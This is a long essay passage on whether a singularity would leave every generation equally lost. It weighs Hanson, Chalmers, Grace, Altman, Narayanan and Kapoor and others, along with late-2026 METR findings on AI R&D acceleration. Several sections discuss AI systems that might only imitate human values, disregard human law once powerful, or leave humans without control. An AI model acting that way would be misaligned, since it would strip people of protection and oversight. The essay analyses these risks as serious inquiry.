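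Newman's arithmetic is correct, and he says that real events would be more complicated. But a million times the effort need not bring a million times the progress, since later discoveries may be harder to make. A discovery on Ceres also wouldn't change anyone's habits on Earth until it had some practical effect there. And his timetable is too slow to leave every generation equally far behind. In 2075, someone born in 1950 would be 125, while someone born in 2055 would be 20 and would have grown up with the robots. Newman acknowledges that the new reality may "feel natural as we live through the changes day by day."

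### How large the change would have to be

Some rough arithmetic helps here. Count one unit of change for every ordinary year since a person turned 20, by which age many habits have settled. Suppose that the transition comes in 2040 and adds *C* units all at once. The person's distance from the new world is then:

distance = (2040 − year of birth − 20) + C

Someone born in 1950 turned 20 in 1970 and is 70 + *C* units away. Someone born in 2010 turns 20 in 2030 and is 10 + *C* units away.

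| Change added by the transition (*C*) | Distance, born 1950 | Distance, born 2010 | Older person's distance divided by younger person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 170 | 110 | 1.55 |
| 500 | 570 | 510 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1,070 | 1,010 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 10,070 | 10,010 | 1.006 |

The older person is 60 units further away in every row, but those 60 units become a smaller share of the total distance as *C* grows. With no singularity, the older person has seven times as far to go. If a century of change happens in a decade, the older person still has about 55 per cent further to go, which is not close to "about the same degree". For the difference to fall to a tenth of the younger person's distance, *C* has to be at least 590.

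The claim about generations therefore requires closer to a millennium of change in a decade than a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a century may be an understatement. In that case, they say, the better comparison is with the most important ideas and inventions of the last thousand years, such as the printing press, calculus, the steam engine and democracy. A thousand years of change would reduce the difference between generations to about 6 per cent.

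Someone could object that we should look at the size of the gap between generations, not its share of the total distance. If two runners are 60 metres apart and the organisers add ten kilometres to the course, the one in front is still 60 metres ahead. Where old and young compete for the same job or flat, a small lead may decide who gets it, however far both are from feeling at home. The share matters more if the question is whether either could manage alone.

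Distance can also exaggerate the difference between two people, because there is a limit to how lost anyone can be. Suppose that every 50 units of change makes half of a person's remaining skills useless. With no transition, the person born in 1950 would still have 38 per cent of the skills they had at 20, and the person born in 2010 would have 87 per cent. After a transition of 100 units, they would have about 9 and 22 per cent. After 500 units, neither would have even a tenth of one per cent. On these assumptions, a transition of 100 units closes much of the gap because both people lose most of their skills, though the younger person still keeps more than twice as much.

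### What the arithmetic leaves out

The table treats all change as movement along a single line, so the person who grew up most recently is always nearest to what comes next. If the transition were at right angles to earlier change, Pythagoras' theorem would give the distances. With *C* at 100, they would be √(70² + 100²), or about 122, for the older person and √(10² + 100²), or about 100, for the younger. The older person would then have only about a fifth further to go, so a century of change would come much closer to leaving the two equally far behind than it does in the table.

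Some older people might even adapt more easily than younger ones. A retired manager who spent thirty years dictating letters to a secretary may find it easier to delegate work to a talking machine than a younger colleague who learned to do everything through menus. Clark reports that Anthropic now hires people early in their careers who more or less grew up with language models, but that very experienced people have also become more valuable. He says the company is limited less by what people can do than by which projects they can imagine. Anthropic is an unusual employer, but this pattern suggests that recent experience isn't the only kind that counts.

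A more serious problem for the claim is that the table does not account for any difference in how well people of different ages adapt. If the younger person learns twice as fast, they would need only about half as long to catch up, even with *C* at 10,000, where the distances are almost identical. More change would not remove this advantage unless there were so much that neither person could catch up within a lifetime. Equal distance therefore supports the claim only in that case, or if the young do not adapt much faster than the old.

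Older people also keep learning after 20. A woman born in 1950 who banks on her phone and video-calls her grandchildren has already covered a good part of her 70 units, so the gap for her is smaller than in the table. For a neighbour of the same age who has done neither, it may be the full 60. Differences between people of the same age could easily be as large as the average difference between old and young.

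The table's transition also happens all at once. If it were instead spread over the ten years from 2040 to 2050, at ten units a year, the people who grew up during it would differ widely. Someone born in 2020 would turn 20 as it began and be 100 units away from the world of 2050. Someone born in 2025 would be 50 units away, and someone born in 2030, who would turn 20 just as it ended, would not be behind at all. Ten years between births would then make a difference of 100 units, while the sixty years between 1950 and 2010 make a difference of only 60. The suggestion in Kirkus Reviews that generations had shrunk to five or six years would fit such a decade much better than it fitted 1970. Compressed change might make grandparents and grandchildren more alike but open a wide gap between teenagers and their younger siblings.

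### Losses in a good outcome

People might learn to live in the later world and still miss what they had before, which would make it alien in the sense of unwelcome. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, has guessed that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction in the coming decades. She is more distressed than that risk alone would make her, because she finds it hard to imagine life staying on course even if everyone survives. She expects to lose, or see badly disrupted, things such as writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people can be useful to each other. She doesn't trust that the replacements would be good, or that anyone could reverse the change.

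The things on Grace's list matter at seventeen and at seventy, so losing them would affect every generation, though not in the same way. A seventy-year-old has already had a working life in which to be useful, while a seventeen-year-old has only prepared for one.

Some people reply that Grace is describing what it feels like to get older. People do spend their youth training for rewards that are no longer available later in life, but in ordinary ageing, somebody younger is training for the new rewards. A teenager's appetite for learning is an advantage when the skills last for decades. If they last only three years, the teenager has the same complaint as the parent, so ageing cannot explain it.

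Others suspect a bias towards the status quo. They say the lament reads much the same with "the industrial revolution" in place of "AI", yet few people now would choose to live in the Middle Ages. Grace answers that people in the past who expected to lose things they liked were often right, and that the loss was sad even if the change was good on balance. The comparison relies on the judgment of people who grew up after the change. A hand-loom weaver in 1820 did not benefit from the cheap shirts his great-great-grandchildren would enjoy. The comparison gives good reason to think that the later world might be a fine place for those born into it, but little reason to think that those who live through the change would lose nothing.

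Chess is a more reassuring example. Computers have been able to beat the best human players for decades, but people still enjoy the game, study it with those same programs, and take pride in improving. Most people have never been the best at anything, yet they still sing and grow tomatoes. So people can stay proud of a skill even when something else is far better at it. The sense of being needed is more fragile. People can enjoy chess even if nobody needs them to play, but a translator needs customers, and someone who is good at fixing boilers likes being asked to help. The old may cope with this better than the young, since anyone who has retired has already had some practice at not being needed by an employer.

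## The view that this is the old conflict between generations, speeded up

Most retired people have watched someone younger take over their job, do it differently and stop asking for advice. Robin Hanson, who argued against Vinge in 1998 that people could understand superhuman minds, thinks much the same would happen to all of humanity after a singularity. He expects the later world to be alien in two senses: unfamiliar, because its most capable inhabitants would have left human skills behind, and unwelcome, because they would have dropped many human values. But he thinks every older generation goes through this, and that a singularity would bring more of it.

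### Growth that has speeded up before

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Hanson replied to Chalmers's argument that machines could design ever smarter machines. He thought the argument was unnecessary because a simple continuation of history would produce the same outcome. He divided history into eras by how long humanity's population or economy took to double.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
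|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 100,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 1,000 years | 100 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 67 times |
| A possible next era | a few months or less | similar, if the pattern holds |

The first figure assumes that the number of foragers grew from ten thousand to ten million in roughly a million years, or about ten doublings. If the next jump were as large as one of the last two, the economy would double every eight to twelve weeks. Hanson added that the industrial era already seems to have had more doublings than the earlier eras did. If eras last a similar number of doublings, a new one should start within a century or so.

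Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, and Hanson acknowledged that the trend might stop. A third jump would also need a cause. The obvious candidate is AI that helps to design better AI, though Hanson thought the case for a third jump didn't need that argument.

Chalmers defined superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Hanson answered that, at many mental tasks, civilisation as a whole had already made a leap of that size over the past hundred thousand years. In his published response, Chalmers said that Hanson had ignored the time involved. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in three hundred years. That might produce people cleverer than anyone now alive, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Chalmers saw no argument for compressing a hundred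 thousand years of growth into a few centuries. This is a little unfair, because the growth eras do provide a weak argument for it.

### What the old have always feared

Chalmers worried mainly that superintelligent systems might treat humans badly and that they might act on the wrong values. Hanson saw both as fears the old have always had about the young.

Chalmers listed four possible fates for humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He preferred integration. Hanson compared isolation to a retirement community, and said that Chalmers wanted his own generation to always be the most capable. Chalmers also hoped that AI systems would value things like scientific progress, peace and justice. Hanson compared this hope to that of elders who want their grandchildren to stay loyal to the clan, the religion and the customs.

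Hanson did not mean the comparison to be comforting. Children start life at the mercy of adults, many of whom are at the mercy of their own children by the end of their lives. In severe shortages, people have killed both infants and the elderly. Hanson also thought that most of our ancestors from a few centuries ago would dislike many of the ways our loyalties have changed since.

He made the same case against Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, in a reply reposted online as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. They had warned that machines superior to us at everything would have no reason to bargain with us. Hanson quoted the warning but replaced "machines" with "descendants", to show that it depended on the speed of change and hardly at all on what the newcomers were made of. If change accelerates while lifespans stay the same, each lifetime contains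 more change, and the generations alive together differ more. For the same reason, a decade of very fast change could divide teenagers from their younger siblings.

### Unaligned with or without AI

By 2023, when chatbots had made human-level AI seem much closer, Hanson had reduced the argument to three assumptions:

1. Human culture is very plastic, so people can come to hold very different values.
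2. Over the past hundred thousand years, cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and habits. AI researchers call a system "unaligned" when its goals differ from its makers' goals. Hanson concluded that our descendants would be unaligned in this sense even if nobody built AI. If the change came soon enough, we would still be alive to quarrel with them, and they would be stronger.

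The second assumption is hard to check because nobody has a unit for measuring cultural change across a hundred thousand years. The third is hard to believe without AI or something like it, since an economy could not keep doubling every few months if each new worker took twenty years to grow up. Hanson's own book about such an economy, *The Age of Em*, describes one populated by human minds copied onto computers. So "even without AI" may be true of slow drift over many centuries, but change fast enough to affect people now alive probably requires artificial minds of some kind.

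### How far this differs from the central claim

For Hanson, every generation that lives long enough finds itself in a world that younger people made, and the question is how much of this happens within one lifetime. He does not see a singularity as a break with everything before it. In the opposing view, it is such a break, and that makes old and young equal.

Still, he has raised the possibility that a decade could bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates. By the rough arithmetic of the previous section, that would leave old and young almost equally far behind, which is close to the claim.

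The two views also agree that people of every age would be left behind. The seventeen-year-old would be on the winning side of an ordinary conflict between generations, but if the new generation consists of machines, he or she would be part of the older generation about fifty years earlier than usual.

A difference of degree can still be large. A pedestrian is much more likely to get out of the way of a car going five miles an hour than one going seventy. Hanson worries less about speed than most people do, and he explained why in a recorded conversation with Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases the exchange in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson said that change would not go faster than we could adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson answered that he meant whoever dominated the economy.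 If that turns out to be AI, the economy could adapt very well while people of every age failed to keep up.

### Pensions and bequests

Older people already use Hanson's remedy, which is to save during their working lives and live on the savings later. Rich countries mostly keep the promises this relies on, although fraud, taxes and inflation reduce what savers receive. He proposed strict legal enforcement of retirement contracts to guard against bad treatment, and bequests to guard against the loss of values. The bequests would pay later generations to keep particular loyalties, but courts now enforce few such terms because people dislike being ruled by "dead hands".

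Hanson pointed out that interest would give the old enormous sums to pay with. At 3 per cent a year, £1,000 grows to about £369,000 in two centuries. But if the whole economy also grows at 3 per cent, the bequest stays the same share of it, and the heirs may be too rich to find it tempting. The bequest gains influence only if it grows faster than the economy.

Hanson argued that much stronger descendants would still pay what they owed, because they would depend on contracts among themselves and would fear that breaking the old ones might undermine the rest. He admitted that this might not work in every scenario, but thought it much easier and safer than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AI systems, and all the systems they go on to build, will keep benign values. In his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, he called people who want that much control "value totalitarians", though he conceded that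 their approach deserved to be among the options.

Retirement contracts would favour the old. A seventy-year-old with a house and a pension already has savings, while a seventeen-year-old has mostly the prospect of fifty years' wages and could lose those to cheaper machines before saving anything. Hanson's *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a blog post summing up his 2023 conversations, supports insurance that would pay out if robots took most jobs. That could close the gap if someone bought it for people too young to buy it themselves.

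### Whether the stronger side would keep the bargain

Chalmers thought the remedy failed because AI systems would have a much greater advantage in power over humans than the young have over the old. Humans might have too little to offer to make cooperation worthwhile, and AI systems might have little reason to respect human law. He said both depended on the systems' motives. Even sharing human motives might not be enough, as the history of indigenous peoples and their invaders suggests.

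In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson replied that Chalmers was implicitly assuming "foom", in which a single machine pulls far ahead of everyone else almost overnight. Hanson considered instead a future in which the next three hundred years bring as much change as the last hundred thousand, through many short generations, each a little more capable than the one before. People many generations apart have always differed enormously in power, but their conflicts stayed manageable because neighbouring generations were roughly equal. Hanson saw no reason why that should change if the same events happened closer together.

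The difficulty with this view is that people separated by many generations have rarely met. A farmer who died in 1500 had nothing to fear from the people of 2000. If change speeded up, a person might still be alive when the fiftieth generation of machines arrived, and would have to hope that each generation had passed on its obligations to the next. Hanson himself says that relative speeds matter most. He might not mind a cancer that advanced ten times faster if other processes went a hundred times faster. But human ageing and learning are among the processes least likely to speed up.

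Hanson partly anticipated this with a thought experiment in which growth stays slow, but a few people in each generation have their brains preserved in plastic, to be revived at various times over the next thousand generations. He doubted that this would make conflict between generations unmanageable. He is probably right that a society could cope with a few helpless people from the distant past. But that is less comforting for the people revived, and in a fast transition we would be in their position.

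### Whether machines would take after us

Hanson's comparison works much better if AI systems are something like children. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which Quillette published in 2023, he argued that they are. He said that for thousands of years, most of what humans pass on has been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, we are giving AI systems our taste for things such as laughter, friendship, music, markets and law because we want them to live among us. He expects them to pass these tastes on to the systems they help to build. He therefore considers them our descendants and thinks it is a mistake to fear them as rival aliens. He expects their values to drift along with ours while they remain a minority of the economy, and to drift with less human influence after that.

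Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, objects that Hanson is too quick to conclude that AI systems will have human-like values from the premise that people will train them to fit into the human economy. An actor can play a devoted nurse for a year without becoming one. Hanson's answer, in Lantz's paraphrase, is that we bring up children the same way. We press them to act as if they shared our values, and eventually they do. A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* replied that this works on children because of how human brains grow and learn, and that an AI without that structure might learn only the behaviour. This seems to me the weakest part of Hanson's case, since his evidence about upbringing comes entirely from humans.

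Carlsmith's second objection is that Hanson takes for granted that law will go on protecting humans once AI systems hold most of the hard power. Hanson thinks law and competition, more than goodwill, already keep the peace among firms and nations. A reader of Carlsmith's essay added that clever people could gang up on everyone else but never do, because they don't think of themselves as a side, and that AI systems might not either. If so, law could survive because AI systems would need it to protect them from one another. It is less clear whether it would still protect humans, who might contribute very little.

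### Whether human values have a core

Katja Grace challenged Hanson's first assumption, that human culture is flexible enough for values to end up almost anywhere. In Lantz's account of their conversation, she thought that the values that change a lot are mostly means to more basic ones, such as enjoying one's experiences, which have hardly changed. She would not mind if her favourite foods changed, so long as she still had food she liked. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people cannot tell which of their goals are basic, such as whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money.

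Hanson also asked what was supposed to count as the core. Someone may accept the loss of a song if hip hop survives, the loss of hip hop if music survives, and the loss of music if people still enjoy something equally difficult and expressive. He could find no principle for where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value.

Both of them have a point, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes a value. People in ancient Egypt liked good food and loved their families, as people do now, but they also worshipped gods whom almost nobody worships today. The narrow description often matters more to someone living through a change. A devout grandmother, for example, may find little comfort in hearing that her grandchildren also hold something sacred.

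Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek would approve of much of the modern world after the first shock. Hanson listed what the Greek might hate, including neglect of the gods, disrespect for elders and promiscuity. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was a practical bargain, which a Greek would give up on learning that worshipping Apollo no longer brought benefits. Carlsmith, too, suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be if they had time to reflect. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested to Hanson that Plato might find our world ordinary after a decade in it. This gives some hope that a seventy-year-old could also adjust to a transformed world, but a decade would be long enough only if that world stayed fairly stable in the meantime.

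Grace's stronger point was that an AI's values might have an entirely different starting point from human values. Even if human values have changed a great deal, the people holding them have all had human bodies and brains. She imagined a world where nothing happened except that a number in a ledger grew, and was sure it would lack whatever she cared about. Hanson thinks such an outcome implausible, but if it happened, it would be unlike any change the young have imposed on the old.

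### Cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson has worried about human culture itself. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) discussed his essay on "modernity's monoculture mistake", and he said at that year's Manifest conference that the problem scared him. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* outlines the talk step by step. Evolution depends more on competition between species than on change within them, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. In the last couple of centuries the number of separate cultures has collapsed, while famine and war have become rarer, so cultures rarely die out. Values still change quickly, but little now weeds out harmful changes. He blames this drift for the worldwide fall in fertility.

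Hanson himself has begun to sound like the older generation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he writes that he loves his culture deeply, but now sees it as broken and feels "betrayed and adrift". Unlike most elders, he objects to values that are bad for a society's survival, whether or not they are unfamiliar to him.

Hanson's newer work weakens his earlier reassurance. In the conversation with Grace, he was most confident that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. If selection among cultures has largely stopped, that is much less certain, at least for human descendants. The long record of generations who quarrelled but coped also comes from a world of many cultures, in which one could fail without bringing down the others. In October 2026, Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people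 find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. He has not turned against artificial descendants despite this worry about culture, having posted "Don't Other AIs" a few weeks earlier.

People who disliked new ways could once stay in a village that those ways had not reached, or move to one. If Hanson is right about a single world culture, far fewer such places remain, for the young as well as the old.

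## The view that life would stay recognisable

Several writers expect that the things most people care about would change little after a singularity, or slowly enough to get used to. They mainly argue that the world would not be alien in the sense of unfamiliar. Some of them accept that nobody can predict the later world, but think people would still know how to live in it. The evidence these writers offer includes habits that people have kept through every earlier change, the time that institutions take to absorb an invention, and the Industrial Revolution, which a few of them regard as a singularity that people have already lived through.

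### Families, games and lakes

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the takeoff had already started. He predicted that ideas and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and that researchers might do a decade's work in a year or even a month. Yet he thought the 2030s might not be so different in the most important ways. People would still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes.

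Altman's reasons are mostly about how people react to change. He says they get used to wonders quickly, so those who were amazed that a computer could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a beautiful novel. Exponential progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, so he expects living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". He also thinks that people are built to care about one another and don't care much about machines, so they will keep finding things to do for each other. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and he has no doubt that the jobs of a thousand years from now will feel important to the people doing them.

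The same farmer would recognise a wedding, a funeral or a quarrel over an inheritance. In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed traits found in every society known to anthropologists, including gossip, jokes, music, play, marriage, mourning and gift-giving. Those societies range from small bands of foragers to industrial states, which differ from one another far more than Britain in 2025 differs from Britain in 1925. If people joke and mourn in all of these societies, they will probably continue to do so despite new machines.

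Some human universals are more likely to last than others. Brown attributed many of them to the way human minds work, but others, such as the use of fire, are very old inventions that were too useful for any society to give up. An invention lasts only until something better replaces it. Many people in cities now go for weeks without seeing a flame, but most still hear gossip regularly.

It is no harder to stay fond of cards or of one's family at seventy than at seventeen. So Altman's argument also implies that age would matter little, but for the opposite reason: the later world would be familiar to everyone in the ways that matter most.

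However, families and lakes last only if whoever is in charge allows them to. Dogs still play, sleep in the sun and grow fond of their companions, much as they did ten thousand years ago, but people decide where they live and whether they have puppies. Someone who listed the universals of dog life would find nearly all of them intact and might not notice that humans were in control. Brown's evidence can't settle whether human life would survive a loss of control, because humans ran every society he drew on.

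In Altman's essay, the good outcome depends on first getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman has since moved some way towards his critics. In a podcast released on 6 December, reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he said that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. He was not very confident that AI could go all the way to improving itself without anything going wrong for people. The familiar life of families and lakes that he described depends on human control, which he now treats as something governments have to secure.

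### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on how slowly people reorganise their work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. "Normal" does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that an invention affects people's lives only at the end of a chain of steps, and that something limits the speed of each step. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference set out the chain roughly like this:

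| Step | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | The language models behind chatbots | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Innovation, which turns the method into a product | A program that helps people write code | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption by individuals | People who make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and dangerous uses call for caution |
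| Adaptation by organisations and society | Software tailored closely to each person | Firms have to reorganise, and laws and norms have to change |

The last step usually takes longest, as it did when factories switched to electricity. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. According to Buteau's summary of research by the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. The share reached half about forty years after the start of the electrical age.

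Narayanan and Kapoor see the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using AI that generates text or images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute, whereas a hospital that wants to change how it treats patients needs meetings, training and often a regulator's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives air traffic control as an example of slow change, because it still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks have become obvious.

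If the change is slow, old and young would not be in the same position. A seventeen-year-old today would be in their forties when much of it arrived, and would have had decades to get used to it. Many of today's seventy-year-olds would see only the beginning. Slow change is therefore a reason to doubt both that the later world would seem alien and that it would seem equally alien to every generation.

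However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not say what comes after that. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They also think superintelligence, as most people conceive it, is an incoherent idea. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a sudden singularity will happen, but only a weak reason to expect a familiar world after one.

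In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani while announcing a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They criticise people who find a bottleneck and stop thinking there. If AI discovers drugs quickly but clinical trials take years, for example, they want to know whether computer simulations or better regulation could make testing faster. Faster testing would bring cures sooner, but removing bottlenecks like this would also shorten the delay that keeps life recognisable.

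### Replacing the planks

The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks institutions will determine the pace of change. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July 2026, he said people would have to rebuild every human institution. He compared this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced until it is unclear whether it is still the same ship. The United States took forty years to make the best use of electricity. He expects AI to take less time, but much longer than the year or two that some people at Anthropic have in mind.

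Cowen's comparison shows how life could stay recognisable even if almost everything changed. When carpenters replace one plank at a time, the crew still know their way around the ship, but a passenger who slept through the whole voyage would wake to find it strange. The speed of change therefore matters, because the crew would be as lost as the passenger if the carpenters replaced half the planks in one night.

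Cowen thinks the change could still be uncomfortable. He imagines that two-thirds of the people who prosper in London by going to good schools and following the rules could lose that position over 20 to 25 years. He also thinks the pressure to adapt depends on age. An eighteen-year-old has to work hard at AI now to avoid falling behind, while Cowen, at 64, could choose to "run out the clock". A retired person could therefore ignore more of the change than a student could, and might find it easier.

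### When people no longer have to do the adapting

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, disputes the slow timetable in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may spend years deciding whether to buy a program that predicts blood poisoning, but the group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Doctors could do this without their hospitals being redesigned, because they can consult a chatbot much as a lawyer consults an assistant.

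Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a very different figure from an American Medical Association survey, which found that about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys probably counted different things, and the argument about speed depends partly on which uses people count.

The AI Futures Project makes a stronger point about AI companies, which can use their own systems to speed up their research before hospitals or courts change anything. The resulting systems might then deal with the remaining obstacles. Factories were slow to electrify because people had to redesign buildings and learn new jobs. A new firm staffed entirely by AI systems would have nobody to retrain and could undercut existing firms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports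 the possibility that very capable systems might solve their own deployment problems. Newman's robots on Ceres would avoid many of the obstacles because there are no permits to wait for there.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a better design would not remove them. This is convincing for some kinds of work. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, whoever runs it. The argument is much less convincing for accounting or software, where little has to happen in the physical world. Laws can also slow change, for as long as people write and enforce them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI reaches recursive self-improvement, in which systems make themselves more capable without human help.

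### A singularity in the past

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) wrote that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He argued that this period had the usual features of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, ordinary life changed in ways that disoriented people, and the old limits of space and time no longer held. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems that processed information and controlled people.

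The economist Brad DeLong took up the idea in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), dividing the change into two stages, with the break at 1870. For most of history nearly everyone farmed, spun, dug or built by hand. In rich countries today, few people do such work, and they mostly control machines. Many of the others teach, nurse, entertain or look after one another. A Strange Loop Canon review of DeLong's later book quotes his reason for choosing 1870. In the 120 years after 1750, the welfare of a typical person in the global North scarcely doubled. Then globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation arrived at about the same time.

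An American born in 1870 was six when Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. By David's figures, only 3 per cent of homes had electric light in 1899, when she was 29. The Wright brothers flew when she was 33, regular radio broadcasts began when she was about 50, and if she reached 75, she lived to hear about the atomic bomb. Some people born earlier managed the change well. The blog Fabius Maximus gives the example of the gunfighter Bat Masterson, who was born on a dirt-floored farm in 1853 and died in 1921 as a sportswriter in a New York full of cars and telephones.

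The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson thinks that we will die in the world we were born into, unlike his mother. She grew up in a small Kentucky town thirty miles from the nearest city, where her family went once a year by overnight steamboat to sell the tobacco crop. Newspapers came by boat once a week, and home entertainment was a piano. Later she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding, and two weeks before she died her daughter phoned her from Thailand.

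Bisson's mother was near the end of her life, and her mind had wandered back to her childhood, when he drove her along the bypass around her town, past the neon signs. She looked around with delight and asked, "What happened here?" The story supports both sides of the question. As an adult she had dealt with the telephone, the car and the aeroplane as they came, but with her mind back in childhood she could not recognise the place. A fast singularity would put everyone in her position on that drive, facing the changes all at once, though the surprise might also be a pleasant one.

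Many people who lived through the early Industrial Revolution had to adapt to a new world without benefiting much from it. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that output per worker rose in this period while real wages stagnated. Wages began to keep up only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

The main difference from a singularity is that human minds remained the most capable throughout, so people who lost work to machines could move into jobs that needed judgement. Shalizi might answer that markets and bureaucracies already do things no individual can understand. But they are made of people, who can go on strike, resign or vote for a different government. Bisson assumes that computers "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us", which is no longer true, since GPT-5.4 Pro gave mathematicians a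 proof about primitive sets that nobody had supplied to it.

The historical argument shows that people can adapt to a huge change in their surroundings within one lifetime. It is much weaker evidence that they could adapt to a world in which machines do the thinking. DeLong's list of modern jobs offers some hope even then, because people may still prefer a human nurse or singer, as Altman expects.

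### Faster models in much the same offices

By late 2026, AI capabilities were rising far faster than everyday life was changing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete in half its attempts, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, or about eightfold a year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

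METR had assessed AI R&D at Anthropic earlier that month. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The public cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

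Offices changed much less. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) described a Gallup survey in which frequent users of AI spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort or in how much they collaborated. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives said that most companies had bought AI tools but had not worked out what to do next. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* (2026), the economist John Quiggin saw very little productivity growth four years after ChatGPT. He compared this with computers, which by 1987 had been around for forty years without a visible effect on productivity statistics. But *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported that output per worker was climbing fast in a few American industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls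 shrank.

Kapoor and his colleagues expected a gap like this. They also think tests exaggerate progress, because AI has improved much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. In their own trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and Kapoor said he was not surprised.

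Mowshowitz interprets the same months differently. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. If the AI Futures Project is right that research inside AI companies comes first, most offices would look ordinary until quite late, so ordinary-looking offices are consistent with both views. They are good evidence that people are slow to reorganise around today's AI, but not of how long a more capable system would take to reorganise things itself.

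A slow start could also be followed by a sudden change. The Human Resources Director report cites Goldman Sachs research suggesting that the wider loss of jobs tends not to come until a recession. If firms put off ten years of changes and then made them all in two, the change would be compressed even though the technology had arrived gradually. Someone who is seventeen now might spend their twenties in an office much like their parents', then have to learn a new way of working in the same year as their parents.

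## The view that the future would be strange but predictable in outline

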